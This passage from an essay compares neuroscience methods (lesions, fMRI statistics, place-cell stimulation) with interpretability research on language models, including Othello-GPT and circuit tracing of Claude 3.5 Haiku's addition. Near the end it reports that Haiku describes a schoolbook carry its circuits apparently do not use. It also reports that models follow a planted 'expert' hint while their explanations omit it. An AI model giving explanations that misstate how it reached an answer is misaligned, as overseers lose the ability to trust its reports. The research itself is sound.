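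The reply is convincing about false positives, because if tuning and rhythms turn up in a system where they mean very little, finding them in a brain is weak evidence of function. It is less convincing as a prediction that the methods will miss the important facts about brains, because Jonas and Kording described their use of the methods as naive and picked three complicated programs, whereas neuroscientists work hard to design tasks that separate one function from another.

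### What a lesion can show

When a behaviour fails without some part, that part might perform the computation, or it might only keep other parts working. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) examines why zebra finches lose their song when researchers suddenly silence a brain area called Nif, yet recover it when the damage is permanent. An adult male sings a learned courtship song that hardly varies. Nif sends excitatory input to HVC, an area essential for the song's timing.

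The team injected a drug that silences neurons into Nif on both sides of the brain in five birds. The birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their song had become variable and unstructured, like that of a young bird beginning to learn or an adult that has lost HVC. Injections just above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the change was not caused by the drug leaking into HVC.

When the team instead destroyed Nif on both sides, the birds resumed singing two days after surgery, with songs similar to their old ones. They had not sung in the meantime, so they could not have relearned the song by practising. To find out what happened during those two days, the team destroyed Nif on one side while recording from HVC on the same side. HVC's activity dropped sharply, and some of the first songs were badly degraded. HVC's resting activity recovered over several hours, and by the second day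 the song was reliably back to normal. HVC activity initially changed more in birds that had lost more of Nif.

So HVC can produce the adult song without Nif but needs time to adjust to the loss of input. Otchy and colleagues call such an input permissive, as opposed to an instructive input, which supplies information or a computation that the behaviour cannot get elsewhere. One area can have both roles in different behaviours, and Nif is essential when a young bird learns its song by imitation.

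They found a similar discrepancy in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing or stimulating the motor cortex disrupted the movement, but rats that had permanently lost the same area performed normally when the researchers tested them five to ten days later.

Permanent lesions can also mislead in the opposite direction, making a part look unimportant. Two areas of a monkey's brain, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, can each trigger rapid eye movements. According to *Methods matter*, a primer on lesion techniques, an animal has only temporary difficulties after losing one of these areas, but lasting difficulties after losing both. If researchers had damaged only one area per animal, they might have concluded that neither was necessary for eye movements.

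Later components of a language model can likewise compensate for an ablated attention head, and Hu and colleagues add that the amount of this self-repair varies between inputs. An average effect can therefore hide inputs on which the head matters a great deal. The network compensates while processing the same text, with its weights unchanged, whereas the finch needed time to adjust.

Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, give the smallest possible example of redundancy. An input X is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. When X is 1, the interventions give:

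| Intervention | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ablate A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ablate B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ablate both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two components back each other up, ablating one at a time makes both look useless. A better experiment is to set X to 0 and force A to 1. The output changes to 1, which shows that A can drive it alone. This intervention is easy to find because the whole system can be described in one sentence. In a large network, backup routes may operate only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which combinations to test.

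### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

Errors can also arise before anyone intervenes, when researchers search a large recording for anything that stands out. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead 3.8-pound salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling.

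The scanner divides the image into small cubes called voxels. For each voxel, the team tested whether the signal differed between the photographs and rest. They counted a difference as significant if chance alone would produce one that large in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tests. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed, including a cluster inside the brain cavity.

Chance easily explains this, because with 8,064 tests and a threshold of 1 in 1,000, about eight voxels should pass even if there is no real signal. Neighbouring voxels also tend to vary together, partly because the software smooths the image, so false positives often form clusters that look like a small active region. At the same threshold, the roughly 60,000 voxels of a human brain would produce about 60 false positives.

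Statisticians commonly correct for this in two ways. The first limits the chance of even one false positive anywhere in the image. Its simplest version divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives each voxel a threshold of about 1 in 160,000. That is too strict when neighbouring voxels are correlated, so the salmon team used a version that accounts for the image's smoothness. The second correction limits the expected share of false positives among the voxels reported as active. With either correction, no voxels counted as active, even when the team relaxed the limit from 5% to 25%.

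All the major software packages already offered such corrections, but researchers did not always use them. In the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues found that between 60% and 75% of the 2008 brain-imaging papers in each of five journals had used them. At one conference poster session, 9 of 42 posters had.

### From an active region to a mental process

A corrected result can still support a wrong conclusion about the mind. Brain scans usually show which areas become active when people carry out a known mental process. Many researchers also reason backwards. If an area is active in their subjects and other studies found it active during language, they conclude that their subjects were using language. Poldrack (2006) called this reverse inference in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* In one of his examples, researchers found that the striatum, an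 area associated with reward, was more active in mother rats when they suckled pups than when they received cocaine. The researchers concluded that suckling was more rewarding.

The inference would be valid if the area were active only during that one process. Otherwise its strength depends on how often the area is active without the process. Let L mean that a task involves language and A that the area is active. Bayes' rule gives

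P(L | A) = P(A | L) P(L) / [P(A | L) P(L) + P(A | not L) P(not L)]

where P(L | A) is the probability of language given activity, and P(L) is its probability before anyone looks at the scan.

Poldrack estimated the other quantities for Broca's area, a region long associated with language, from a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons.

| | Language study | Other study |
|---|---|---|
| Area active | 166 | 199 |
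| Area not active | 703 | 2,154 |
| Share active | 19.1% | 8.5% |

If language is as likely as not beforehand, so that P(L) = 0.5, activity raises the probability to

0.191 × 0.5 / (0.191 × 0.5 + 0.085 × 0.5) ≈ 0.69

The ratio of the two shares, about 2.3, is the Bayes factor, the number by which the evidence multiplies the odds. By convention, a factor between 1 and 3 counts as weak evidence and one above 10 as strong. The result also depends on the starting probability. If that is 0.2, the same scan raises it only to 0.36. Researchers tend to use reverse inference when the task was not designed to involve the process, so the starting probability may well be low.

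Poldrack's figures came from a cube 20 mm wide. A 4 mm cube gave a Bayes factor of 4.5 and a 40 mm cube gave 1.7, so smaller regions were more selective. He also recommended choosing tasks that make the mental process being inferred likely, and adding behavioural evidence such as response times. The figures are rough because "language" covers many different processes and the studies in a database are not a random sample of what brains do.

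He noted that inference from any observable measure has the same limits. This includes inference from a neural network's activations. Suppose a feature labelled "deception" is active in 90% of a model's deceptive answers and 10% of its honest ones. The Bayes factor is 9, much higher than the one for Broca's area. But if 1% of answers are deceptive, an answer in which the feature is active has only about an 8% chance of being deceptive.

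### Random networks as controls

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so testing a method on one is like scanning the dead salmon. Méloux and colleagues did this with a randomly initialised version of BERT, an older language model from Google, and 300 sentences from film reviews. They tested many summaries of the network's activity for a correlation with whether a review was positive. They did not correct for the number of tests, and several correlations were statistically significant. A correction would remove these. But a simple probe also predicted the sentiment of reviews better than chance, which is harder to dismiss as a statistical accident.

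Unlike the salmon, a random network still receives real text. "Wonderful" and "terrible" enter as different vectors. Random layers scramble those vectors but may not erase the difference between them, and a probe can learn to use what remains. The probe then detects real information, but it is a mistake to conclude that the network computed it.

Méloux and colleagues therefore propose comparing the trained network with many random ones instead of with guessing. A researcher applies the same method to B random networks and calculates

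p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If none of 100 random networks does as well as the trained one, the p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. They tried this test on three probing tasks.

For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin. The test could not distinguish any layer from the random networks, though the trained model's advantage over them grew in later layers. The failure to distinguish them is not evidence that BERT represents nothing about sentiment, because the probes received only an average over each sentence and the experiment used only 1,000 sentences.

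For parts of speech, only probes of the middle layers did significantly better than probes of the random networks. Much of a word's grammar can be predicted from the word itself, so a probe can recover it before any layer has processed the word.

The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small model, Pythia-160m. This time the team randomised the layers but kept the trained vectors that represent each token at the input. A linear probe on those vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer. The probe did better with trained layers than with random ones, clearly so in the later layers. The model had therefore learned most of the geography that the probe found, but stored it in the token vectors, and the trained layers added a smaller amount.

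Saliency maps and sparse autoencoders have the same problem as probes. Adebayo and colleagues reported in 2018 that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most, can remain plausible after the network's weights are randomised. Heap and colleagues found in 2025 that sparse autoencoders recover apparently interpretable features from randomly initialised transformers. The likely reason is again the input, since text is already structured before a network processes it. A feature that is active only for French words may describe the activations well without revealing anything about what training produced. An easily described feature or neuron is therefore weak evidence about learned computation unless features from a random network are harder to describe.

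Methods that intervene on the network have the same problem. In causal abstraction, researchers propose an algorithm, match its variables to parts of the network's activity, and check whether swapping those parts between runs changes the output as the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that existing methods of this kind can, in general, produce explanations for random networks. A sufficiently complicated matching can carry out the algorithm itself, much as a complex probe can learn the task it is supposed to detect.

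Méloux and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. They should state which questions the explanation has to answer, such as what the output would be if certain heads were missing, and which kinds of explanation they will consider. The error of an explanation e is then its average error over those questions:

L(e) = average over q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

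where D measures how far apart two answers are. Along with this error, researchers should report how much the explanation varies with the data and the random seed, and how it compares with explanations of networks that lack the mechanism. If several explanations do equally well, as often happens with circuits, they should report all of them.

Méloux and colleagues point out that many of the fixes for these failures so far, such as random baselines and limits on a probe's complexity, have been statistical remedies that people introduced one case at a time. That seems a fair reply to researchers who would blame particular methods and expect better ones to solve the problem. Several of the controls take a single run of the network or less, so computing time is no great obstacle. Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work, which is sensible because a researcher still looking for hypotheses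 has nothing to test yet.

They also say a fully random network is too easy to beat and suggest stricter comparisons. Researchers can randomise a single block of layers to see whether it contributes anything. They can also check partially trained versions of the same network to see whether a feature appears before the ability it is supposed to explain. Randomly rotating the activations is a demanding control for claims about individual neurons, because it keeps all the information but mixes the neurons' activations together. It is useless as a control for an ordinary linear probe, which can undo the rotation.

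None of these comparisons would have caught the mistake about Donkey Kong. A chip with randomly connected transistors would almost certainly not start any game, so the finding that 186 transistors each stopped one game would easily pass a comparison with it. The lesions had real, repeatable effects, and the mistake was to name the transistors after the games.

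## Internal maps: rats in mazes and a network trained on Othello

Researchers have used the word "map" for part of a rat's brain and for the activations of a small network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. In both cases, they first studied behaviour, then made recordings and then intervened.

A cognitive map is an internal representation of places and the relations between them that does not depend on the animal's current location. In the 1940s many psychologists thought that rats had no such map and learned only responses to stimuli, such as turning left at the end of the first corridor. Both accounts predict the same behaviour while a rat runs its usual route, so the psychologist Edward Tolman tested them by blocking that route.

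### Tolman's sunburst maze

In 1946 Tolman and two colleagues trained 56 rats to cross a platform and follow a runway with several right-angled bends to food. They then blocked the runway and offered 18 new straight paths radiating from the platform. A rat that had learned only a series of turns would have no reason to prefer the path that pointed toward the food. Of the 53 rats that chose a path, 19 (36%) took that one, against about 8% expected by chance.

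This became one of the best-known results in psychology, but it has replicated poorly. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) collected 13 published studies with 47 experiments on rats, monkeys and people. Subjects took the shortcut more often than chance in only 17% of the experiments. They preferred paths next to the blocked one in 32% and had no preference in 26%. If an animal had learned to set off in a certain direction from the platform, as the stimulus-response account holds, we would expect it to choose a neighbouring path.

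The only lamp in the original experiment's room stood behind the food, so the rats might simply have walked towards the light. Later teams moved the lamp and found that rats hardly ever followed it, although people in virtual versions of the maze often did. If a rat took one of the six leftmost paths, which led away from the food, Tolman's team counted its second choice instead. A rat could also find a shortcut without a map by keeping a running total of its own movements, which gives the direction of the food. Such totals are imprecise, so some rats should have taken the paths on either side of the shortcut, but Tolman's rats chose those less often than chance. Duvelle and Grieves found no satisfactory explanation for the difference between the 1946 result and the later ones.

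Failing to take the shortcut is not good evidence against a map either. A shortcut supports the map account only if the path is new to the rat, but new surroundings tend to make rats anxious or curious, which may leave them with little interest in food. There is also some dispute about what Tolman was claiming. In *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, Delmore (2025) argues that people distort his 1948 article on cognitive maps when they read it as an early explanation of behaviour in terms of internal representations.

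### Place cells

John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky found better evidence by recording from the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain. They discovered place cells, neurons that fire mainly when the animal is in one part of its surroundings, called the cell's place field. According to the review *A Prefrontal-Hippocampal Comparator for Goal-Directed Behavior*, rats that went blind early in life have place cells very similar to those of sighted rats, so the cells do not simply respond to a view. When researchers prevented rats from moving, however, the cells' firing hardly depended on location.

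Place cells also carry information about where the animal wants to go. Ormond and O'Keefe (2022), in *Hippocampal place cells have goal-oriented vector fields during navigation*, recorded from rats as they crossed a honeycomb-shaped maze to reach a goal. The cells' firing depended on the rat's direction as well as its location, and each cell's preferred directions converged on a point. These points clustered around the goal, and when the experimenters moved the goal, the points shifted towards its new location.

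A rat could use such information to navigate very well, but the recordings do not show that it does. Causal evidence did exist for the hippocampus as a whole. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* lists studies with lesions, drugs and genetic changes that support its role in a cognitive map. But lesions and drugs affect everything around the place cells too, so they cannot isolate what the place cells contribute.

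### Stimulating place cells

Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, activated chosen place cells in mice. The neurons contained one protein that glowed when the cell was active and another that made the cell fire when a laser hit it. The team could record from about 600 neurons at a time, identify the place cells and the location where each one fired, and then switch on the ones they wanted.

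Each mouse ran along a two-metre virtual track with its head held still. To get sugar water, it had to stop in a reward zone near the far end and lick. If it licked more than ten times outside the zone, or ran into the back wall, the trial failed. In the middle of the track, before the reward zone, the team stimulated one of three groups of cells for a second:

- When they stimulated place cells for the reward zone, the mice licked more at that spot, although they had not yet reached the zone.
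- When they stimulated place cells for the start of the track, the mice did not lick more. They overshot the reward zone more often than in the sessions with reward-zone cells.
- When they stimulated cells without place fields, neither licking nor the time spent beyond the reward zone changed significantly, even though more neurons responded than in the other two conditions.

On average, only about 15 reward-zone cells responded to the laser, and they responded less strongly than when the mouse was really in the zone.

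These cells are normally active while the mouse is slowing down and licking, so they may represent licking rather than the place. But stimulating the start cells made mice run too far, as expected if they were misled into placing themselves nearer the start, and a signal to lick would not explain that. The start-cell results come from only seven mice, however. The stimulation also suppressed other place cells, and afterwards many place fields had shifted towards the middle of the track.

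Even so, this is strong evidence that mice use the information in place cells to decide where to act. The evidence covers only position along a single line. Tolman's rats would also have needed to know how places relate to one another to work out a new route, and a straight track cannot test that.

### A network that saw only moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A legal move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs change colour. A square may change colour many times in a game, so its current state depends on a long series of moves.

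In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal play. Its input was a list of moves, each a token for one of the 60 squares that start empty. The network was not told the rules or shown the board, or even told that C4 is next to B4. On new games, its first choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To test whether it had memorised games, the team trained another copy without any game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

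As with the rats, the behaviour could come from a map or from many learned associations. So the team trained linear probes and more complex two-layer probes to read from the residual stream whether each square was black, white or empty. The table gives the error rates at the best layer, including for a second model trained on about 112,000 games by expert players.

| Network | Linear probe | Two-layer probe |
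|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on expert games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The two-layer probe probably did not compute the board state by itself, because on the random network it was barely better than the linear probe. Training the Othello network must have put the board state into a form that the probe could decode.

The team then edited the board. To turn a white disc black, they changed the activations x in small steps:

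x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

L measures how far the probe's reading is from the desired board, and α sets the size of the step. The researchers made this edit at the latest move and repeated it in several successive layers, because the next layer partly restored the original disc. If the edited board had N legal moves, they compared these with the model's N most probable moves, counting as errors any illegal moves included and any legal moves left out. Over 1,000 cases, the model averaged 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 without the edit.

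They repeated the test with 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce and found an average of 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59. This result is more impressive because the model cannot have learned in training which moves tend to follow an impossible position.

### Why "mine" and "yours" worked

Because linear probes did badly, Li and colleagues concluded that the board representation was essentially nonlinear. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) reached a different conclusion by changing the labels. They trained linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), and the best accuracy rose from 75% to 99.6%.

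To see why, let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The colour of a disc is the product of the two:

| Owner (m) | To move (t) | Colour (m × t) |
|---|---|---|
| mine, +1 | black, +1 | black, +1 |
| yours, −1 | white, −1 | black, +1 |
| mine, +1 | white, −1 | white, −1 |
| yours, −1 | black, +1 | white, −1 |

Suppose the activations represent m and t along two directions. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum, am + bt + k, and output "black" if the sum is positive. The two black rows require a + b + k > 0 and −a − b + k > 0, which add up to k > 0. The two white rows require a − b + k < 0 and −a + b + k < 0, which add up to k < 0. No choice of weights can therefore get all four rows right, but a two-layer probe can compute the product mt.

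This also explains the 75% figure. About 53% of the squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 77% of the time (0.53 + 0.47/2).

The new labels, "mine" and "yours", suit the game because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players once the colours are swapped. They also suit the network, because each layer takes weighted sums of the residual stream and so can use these labels immediately. Some attention heads attended only to the current player's earlier moves and others only to the opponent's. Nanda and colleagues could also flip a disc in the network's internal board by adding one vector at every layer, which left 0.10 errors per board, about the same as the more complicated edits.

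So a probe may fail because the researcher chose the wrong variable. Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting preconceptions onto a model. In their example from physics, a neuron's value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly but squared distance linearly, and Newton's law of gravity uses squared distance.

### Information that is present but unused

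A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. The researcher gives every word an arbitrary label, so that "cat" is always 7 and "run" is always 3, and trains the same kind of probe to predict the labels. Since the labels have nothing to do with what the network learned, the probe can only memorise them. Its selectivity is

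accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose one probe identifies parts of speech with 97% accuracy and scores 92% on the control task, while a second scores 95% and 60%. The second probe is better evidence about the network, despite its lower accuracy. A control task shows how much of a probe's success could come from memorisation, whereas a random network shows how much comes from the input.

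Neither control shows that the network uses the information. Hu and colleagues cite two 2021 studies on this point. Ravichander and colleagues found that language models encode linguistic properties that their task does not require. Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy does not reliably indicate how much the property affects the model's behaviour. For example, a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative might encode the tense of every verb and never use it.

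The same is true of brains. Grootswagers and colleagues reported in 2018 that they could decode the category of what a person was looking at from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of those patterns predicted how people categorised what they saw. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* argues that an experimenter can read a pattern that the rest of the cortex does not. If a person tends to make mistakes on the same trials as the decoder, the decoded region is more likely to contribute to the decision. However, a picture that is hard to see could cause both kinds of mistake. Stimulating place cells and editing the network's representation of the Othello board are better tests because they change the information directly.

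Even the Othello edits do not show that the model always relies on the board. If it did, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30 onwards the moves often appeared first, even when they required only 90% of the board to be correct, or only the squares that make the moves legal. Few empty squares remain late in a game and most of them are legal moves, so the model may be able to use a simpler cue. But editing the board in the second half of the game still worked, with 0.112 errors against 1.988. The model probably has more than one way to find a legal move.

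### Many local rules

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, studied how the network computes the board and the legal moves. Their best guess was that it uses a large collection of rules, each covering a small part of the board, rather than a compact algorithm. One rule is roughly that if someone has played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 are more likely to be "yours". This is wrong whenever B4 or C4 is "mine", and later layers have to correct it.

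They found similar rules for choosing moves. Of the 1,036 local patterns of discs that can make a move legal, neurons in three layers, each devoted to a single square, detected 75.2% almost perfectly. In most of the relevant layers, ablating such a neuron lowered the probability the network gave to its square, but only by 1.5% on average. In the last layer, ablation raised the probability by 15%, so those neurons apparently make legal moves less likely. Other neurons respond mainly to how many moves have been played, which helps because a corner cannot be legal in the first few moves.

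Lin and colleagues said they could not rule out a compact algorithm alongside the rules. Commenters on the post questioned whether the two differ, because a short program that checks every square in a loop would become many separate local checks if it ran in parallel. Another reader pointed out that a transformer cannot feed the finished board from one move back into its early layers to compute the next. Updating the board one move at a time would take up to 60 steps, and Othello-GPT has eight layers, so fallible rules that later layers correct may be close to the best it can do.

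These replies seem right, and they suggest that local rules and a map are compatible. Many of the rules that Lin and colleagues found update or read squares of the board, so they help explain how the network computes its map. It would be a more serious problem for the map hypothesis if the network's predictions for the same position depended on how the game had reached it.

### Is the map coherent?

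Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, found this in the version of Othello-GPT trained on expert games. As Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) summarise the results in *From States to Dynamics*, the model would predict a move after one opening and reject it after another that produced the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games went on to contain illegal moves. The version trained on random games did not have these problems.

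Replacing a move, like blocking a rat's usual runway, forces the system off familiar routes. The expert-trained model had seen far fewer games, and experts avoid most legal positions because they are bad. Probes also recovered the board less accurately from this model, with an error of 9.4% against 1.7% for the other model. The claim that Othello-GPT has a map is therefore well supported for one set of training data and doubtful for the other, although the architecture is the same.

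Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the original finding by training seven language models on Othello, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy without using labelled examples, and the features were similar across models. The map is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one network, although reading a board from seven models does not show that all seven use it.

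Cao and colleagues examined the rules as well as the board, and found that linear probes could separate legal from illegal moves and distinguish between kinds of violation, such as playing on an occupied square. They then tried to detect illegal moves without labels by measuring how much the activations changed from one turn to the next. Given one illegal and one legal move, the method scored the illegal one higher about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A sparse autoencoder raised this to about 75%. That is still a fairly weak detector, and they left causal tests for later. Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, had already found that neurons for the trapping rule are concentrated in layers 5 and 6.

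The most informative of the newer tests, *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026), trained each network on a pair of games with different rules. In one variant, a player removes trapped discs instead of flipping them. Editing the network's internal board for this variant worked nearly as well with the direction that represented a disc in ordinary Othello as with the variant's own direction, so the network had not built two separate maps.

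In another variant, Chawla and colleagues kept the rules but scrambled the tokens, so that the token for one square now meant another. The best possible rotation raised the average similarity between the two sets of board directions from 0.03 to 0.98, where 1 means identical. Random directions reached only 0.68. They then fed the network an ordinary game and applied one fixed rotation to its activations. The network correctly predicted moves for the scrambled game, and this worked at every layer but the last.

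Sharing a map is a problem when the same list of moves is legal in both games but leads to different boards. Chawla and colleagues found that the network handles this with a small group of components in its middle layers that represent which game is being played. By changing these components' activity, they could control which game's rules the network applied to such a list.

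## How a language model adds, and how it says it adds

The Othello network outputs only moves, so nobody can ask it how it chose one. A chat model will answer such a question, and researchers can compare its answer with what they find inside the model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for the sum 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

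### Two paths to 95

Haiku works out the rough size of the sum and its last digit at the same time. On one path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. On the other, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to a feature for that pair of endings, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95. The estimate can be wrong by a few units without affecting the answer, but an estimate of 89 would give 85.

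Lindsey and colleagues call the features for pairs of endings "lookup table" features, because Haiku has memorised the sums of one-digit numbers, as many people have. There is a mathematical reason for this intermediate step. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is high enough. Let u(a) be what it receives from the first number and v(b) what it receives from the second, and suppose it is active when u(a) + v(b) > 0. A feature that detects sums of 5 has to be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, so

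u(1) + v(4) > 0 and u(2) + v(3) > 0

If a feature for sums of 5 is active whenever u(a) + v(b) > 0, where a and b are the numbers being added, then u(1) + v(4) > 0 and u(2) + v(3) > 0. Adding these inequalities gives [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)] > 0. At least one bracket must be positive, so the feature is also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which do not make 5. A network therefore can't compute a general feature for the sum of two separate numbers in one step.

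### Building an attribution graph

The evidence for the two paths comes from an attribution graph, a diagram of the features active on one prompt and of how strongly they affect one another and the output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how to build one:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that reproduces the output of the model's multilayer perceptrons using only a few active features at a time. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to that layer's output and to all later ones. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.
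2. Run the model on the prompt. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real one, add the difference as an "error node", so that the totals match exactly.
3. Keep the attention patterns and the normalisation factors fixed at their values from that run. The direct effects of features on one another are then linear.
4. Calculate the strength of the arrow from feature s to feature t as a × w, where a is the activation of s and w is how much each unit of it adds to the input of t. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input.
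5. Delete the weakest nodes, which typically leaves about a tenth of them and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Then group similar features by hand and label the groups.

The labels are unusually easy to check in arithmetic, because the team could record every feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. These recordings exposed several mistakes. For example, the team had used examples of ordinary text to label one feature as "sums ending in 5", when it was actually a feature for the endings 6 and 9.

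### Testing the two paths

The graph describes the transcoder's version of the computation, so Ameisen and colleagues tested its predictions in Haiku itself. They suppressed groups of features by setting each activation to the negative of its original value. Suppressing the features for the final 6 also suppressed the rest of the last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98. Suppressing the size features had the reverse effect on the two paths. When they suppressed the final 9 instead, Haiku answered 91. Adding the remaining digit to itself would explain the 8 in 98 (9 + 9 = 18) but not the 1 in 91 (6 + 6 = 12), and they warn against reading much into the exact digits.

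The same lookup feature was active in text that contained no sums. In one case, Haiku was about to predict the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for endings 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that Haiku uses the feature to add, since nothing in the citation looks like an addition problem.

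No single number measures how much of the computation a graph misses. Haiku's largest transcoder had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. In one sample graph, made with a smaller transcoder, error nodes supplied roughly a fifth of the input to the nodes that mattered. Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published come from that quarter.

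Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph also can't show why a head attended to one token and not another. When Haiku answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to the letter B in the question but didn't show how the model knew that B was right. This is less of a problem for addition, since the crucial step takes place in the perceptrons.

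Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested circuit tracing on a task whose mechanism an earlier team had already partly worked out. GPT-2 Small, an old, small language model, had to complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. The earlier team had found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress years before it. Goodfire's graph contained features for large numbers, but the most influential feature promoted the same late years whatever the starting year, so it favoured 62 even for a war that began in 1790. The method found relevant features, but they seemed to divide the work differently from the network's own neurons.

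### "Carried the 1"

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku for the sum in one word, then asked it to explain briefly how it got the answer. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, "carried the 1" and added the tens. The graph for the one-word answer had the same kinds of features as before. Haiku correctly described combining 6 and 9 separately, but the graph contains no sign of a carry or of 3 + 5 + 1.

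The interventions are weaker evidence against a carry than they appear. Both 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 carry a one, so the schoolbook method also predicts 98 and 1998. The size path stayed mostly intact when the team suppressed the last-digit path, which is better evidence because in the schoolbook method the tens depend on the units. A clearer test would insert the feature for a pair that does not carry, such as endings 1 and 2. The answer to 36 + 59 should then be 83 if Haiku carries and 93 if the size path works independently.

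Suppose that Haiku does not carry digits when it adds. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that it lacks insight into its own method. They plausibly suggest that Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while a separate process in training shaped the circuits it uses to add. People may do something similar when they explain their choices with common theories about why people act as they do.

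But Haiku may also have taken the question to be about how to add. Someone who remembered that 36 + 59 is 95 might give a child the same reply, because a method the child can check is more useful. On this reading, the reply was not a report on an internal process, so it can't be a failed report. The exchange fits both readings, but the second gives no reason to think that Haiku could have described its internal process accurately.

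Researchers could ask a clearer question by specifying that they mean the model's own computation and offering several descriptions to choose from. A correct choice would still prove little for models trained after March 2025, which may have read about the two paths. In a better experiment, researchers would weaken the last-digit path on some runs and the size path on others, insert "95" as the answer every time so that the text stays the same, and ask the model which path they had weakened. If the model's reports matched the changes, it would have some access to its own computation, and its original reply would look more like a misunderstanding of the question.

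If the model's reports did not follow its computation, the model might still have misunderstood the question. Training it on examples with known answers could remove that doubt, but success after training would not show that the model had access to its computation before. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trains models this way and tests whether they describe their own internal mechanisms better than explainers derived from other models do, a comparison needed to establish privileged access.

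A reply can also depend on an internal state without mentioning it. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave small open models multiple-choice questions along with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a certain wrong option. In three models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. The models' explanations rarely mentioned the expert. To test whether the explanations still depended on which option the expert had named, Eftekharizadeh edited the models' activations. In the strongest case, editing along a direction that predicted the option very accurately also changed the probabilities of the explanation's next token. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels produced 61 to 76% of the effect. The addition experiment would need a similar control, such as an equally large change to features unrelated to the digits.

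Nobody appears to have published this experiment for addition, or repeated the original comparison on a newer Claude model.

### Adding angles

Two other accounts of addition start from how a model represents a number. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three open models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They found that much of the activity for a number a can be described by nine quantities, which are a itself and

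cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

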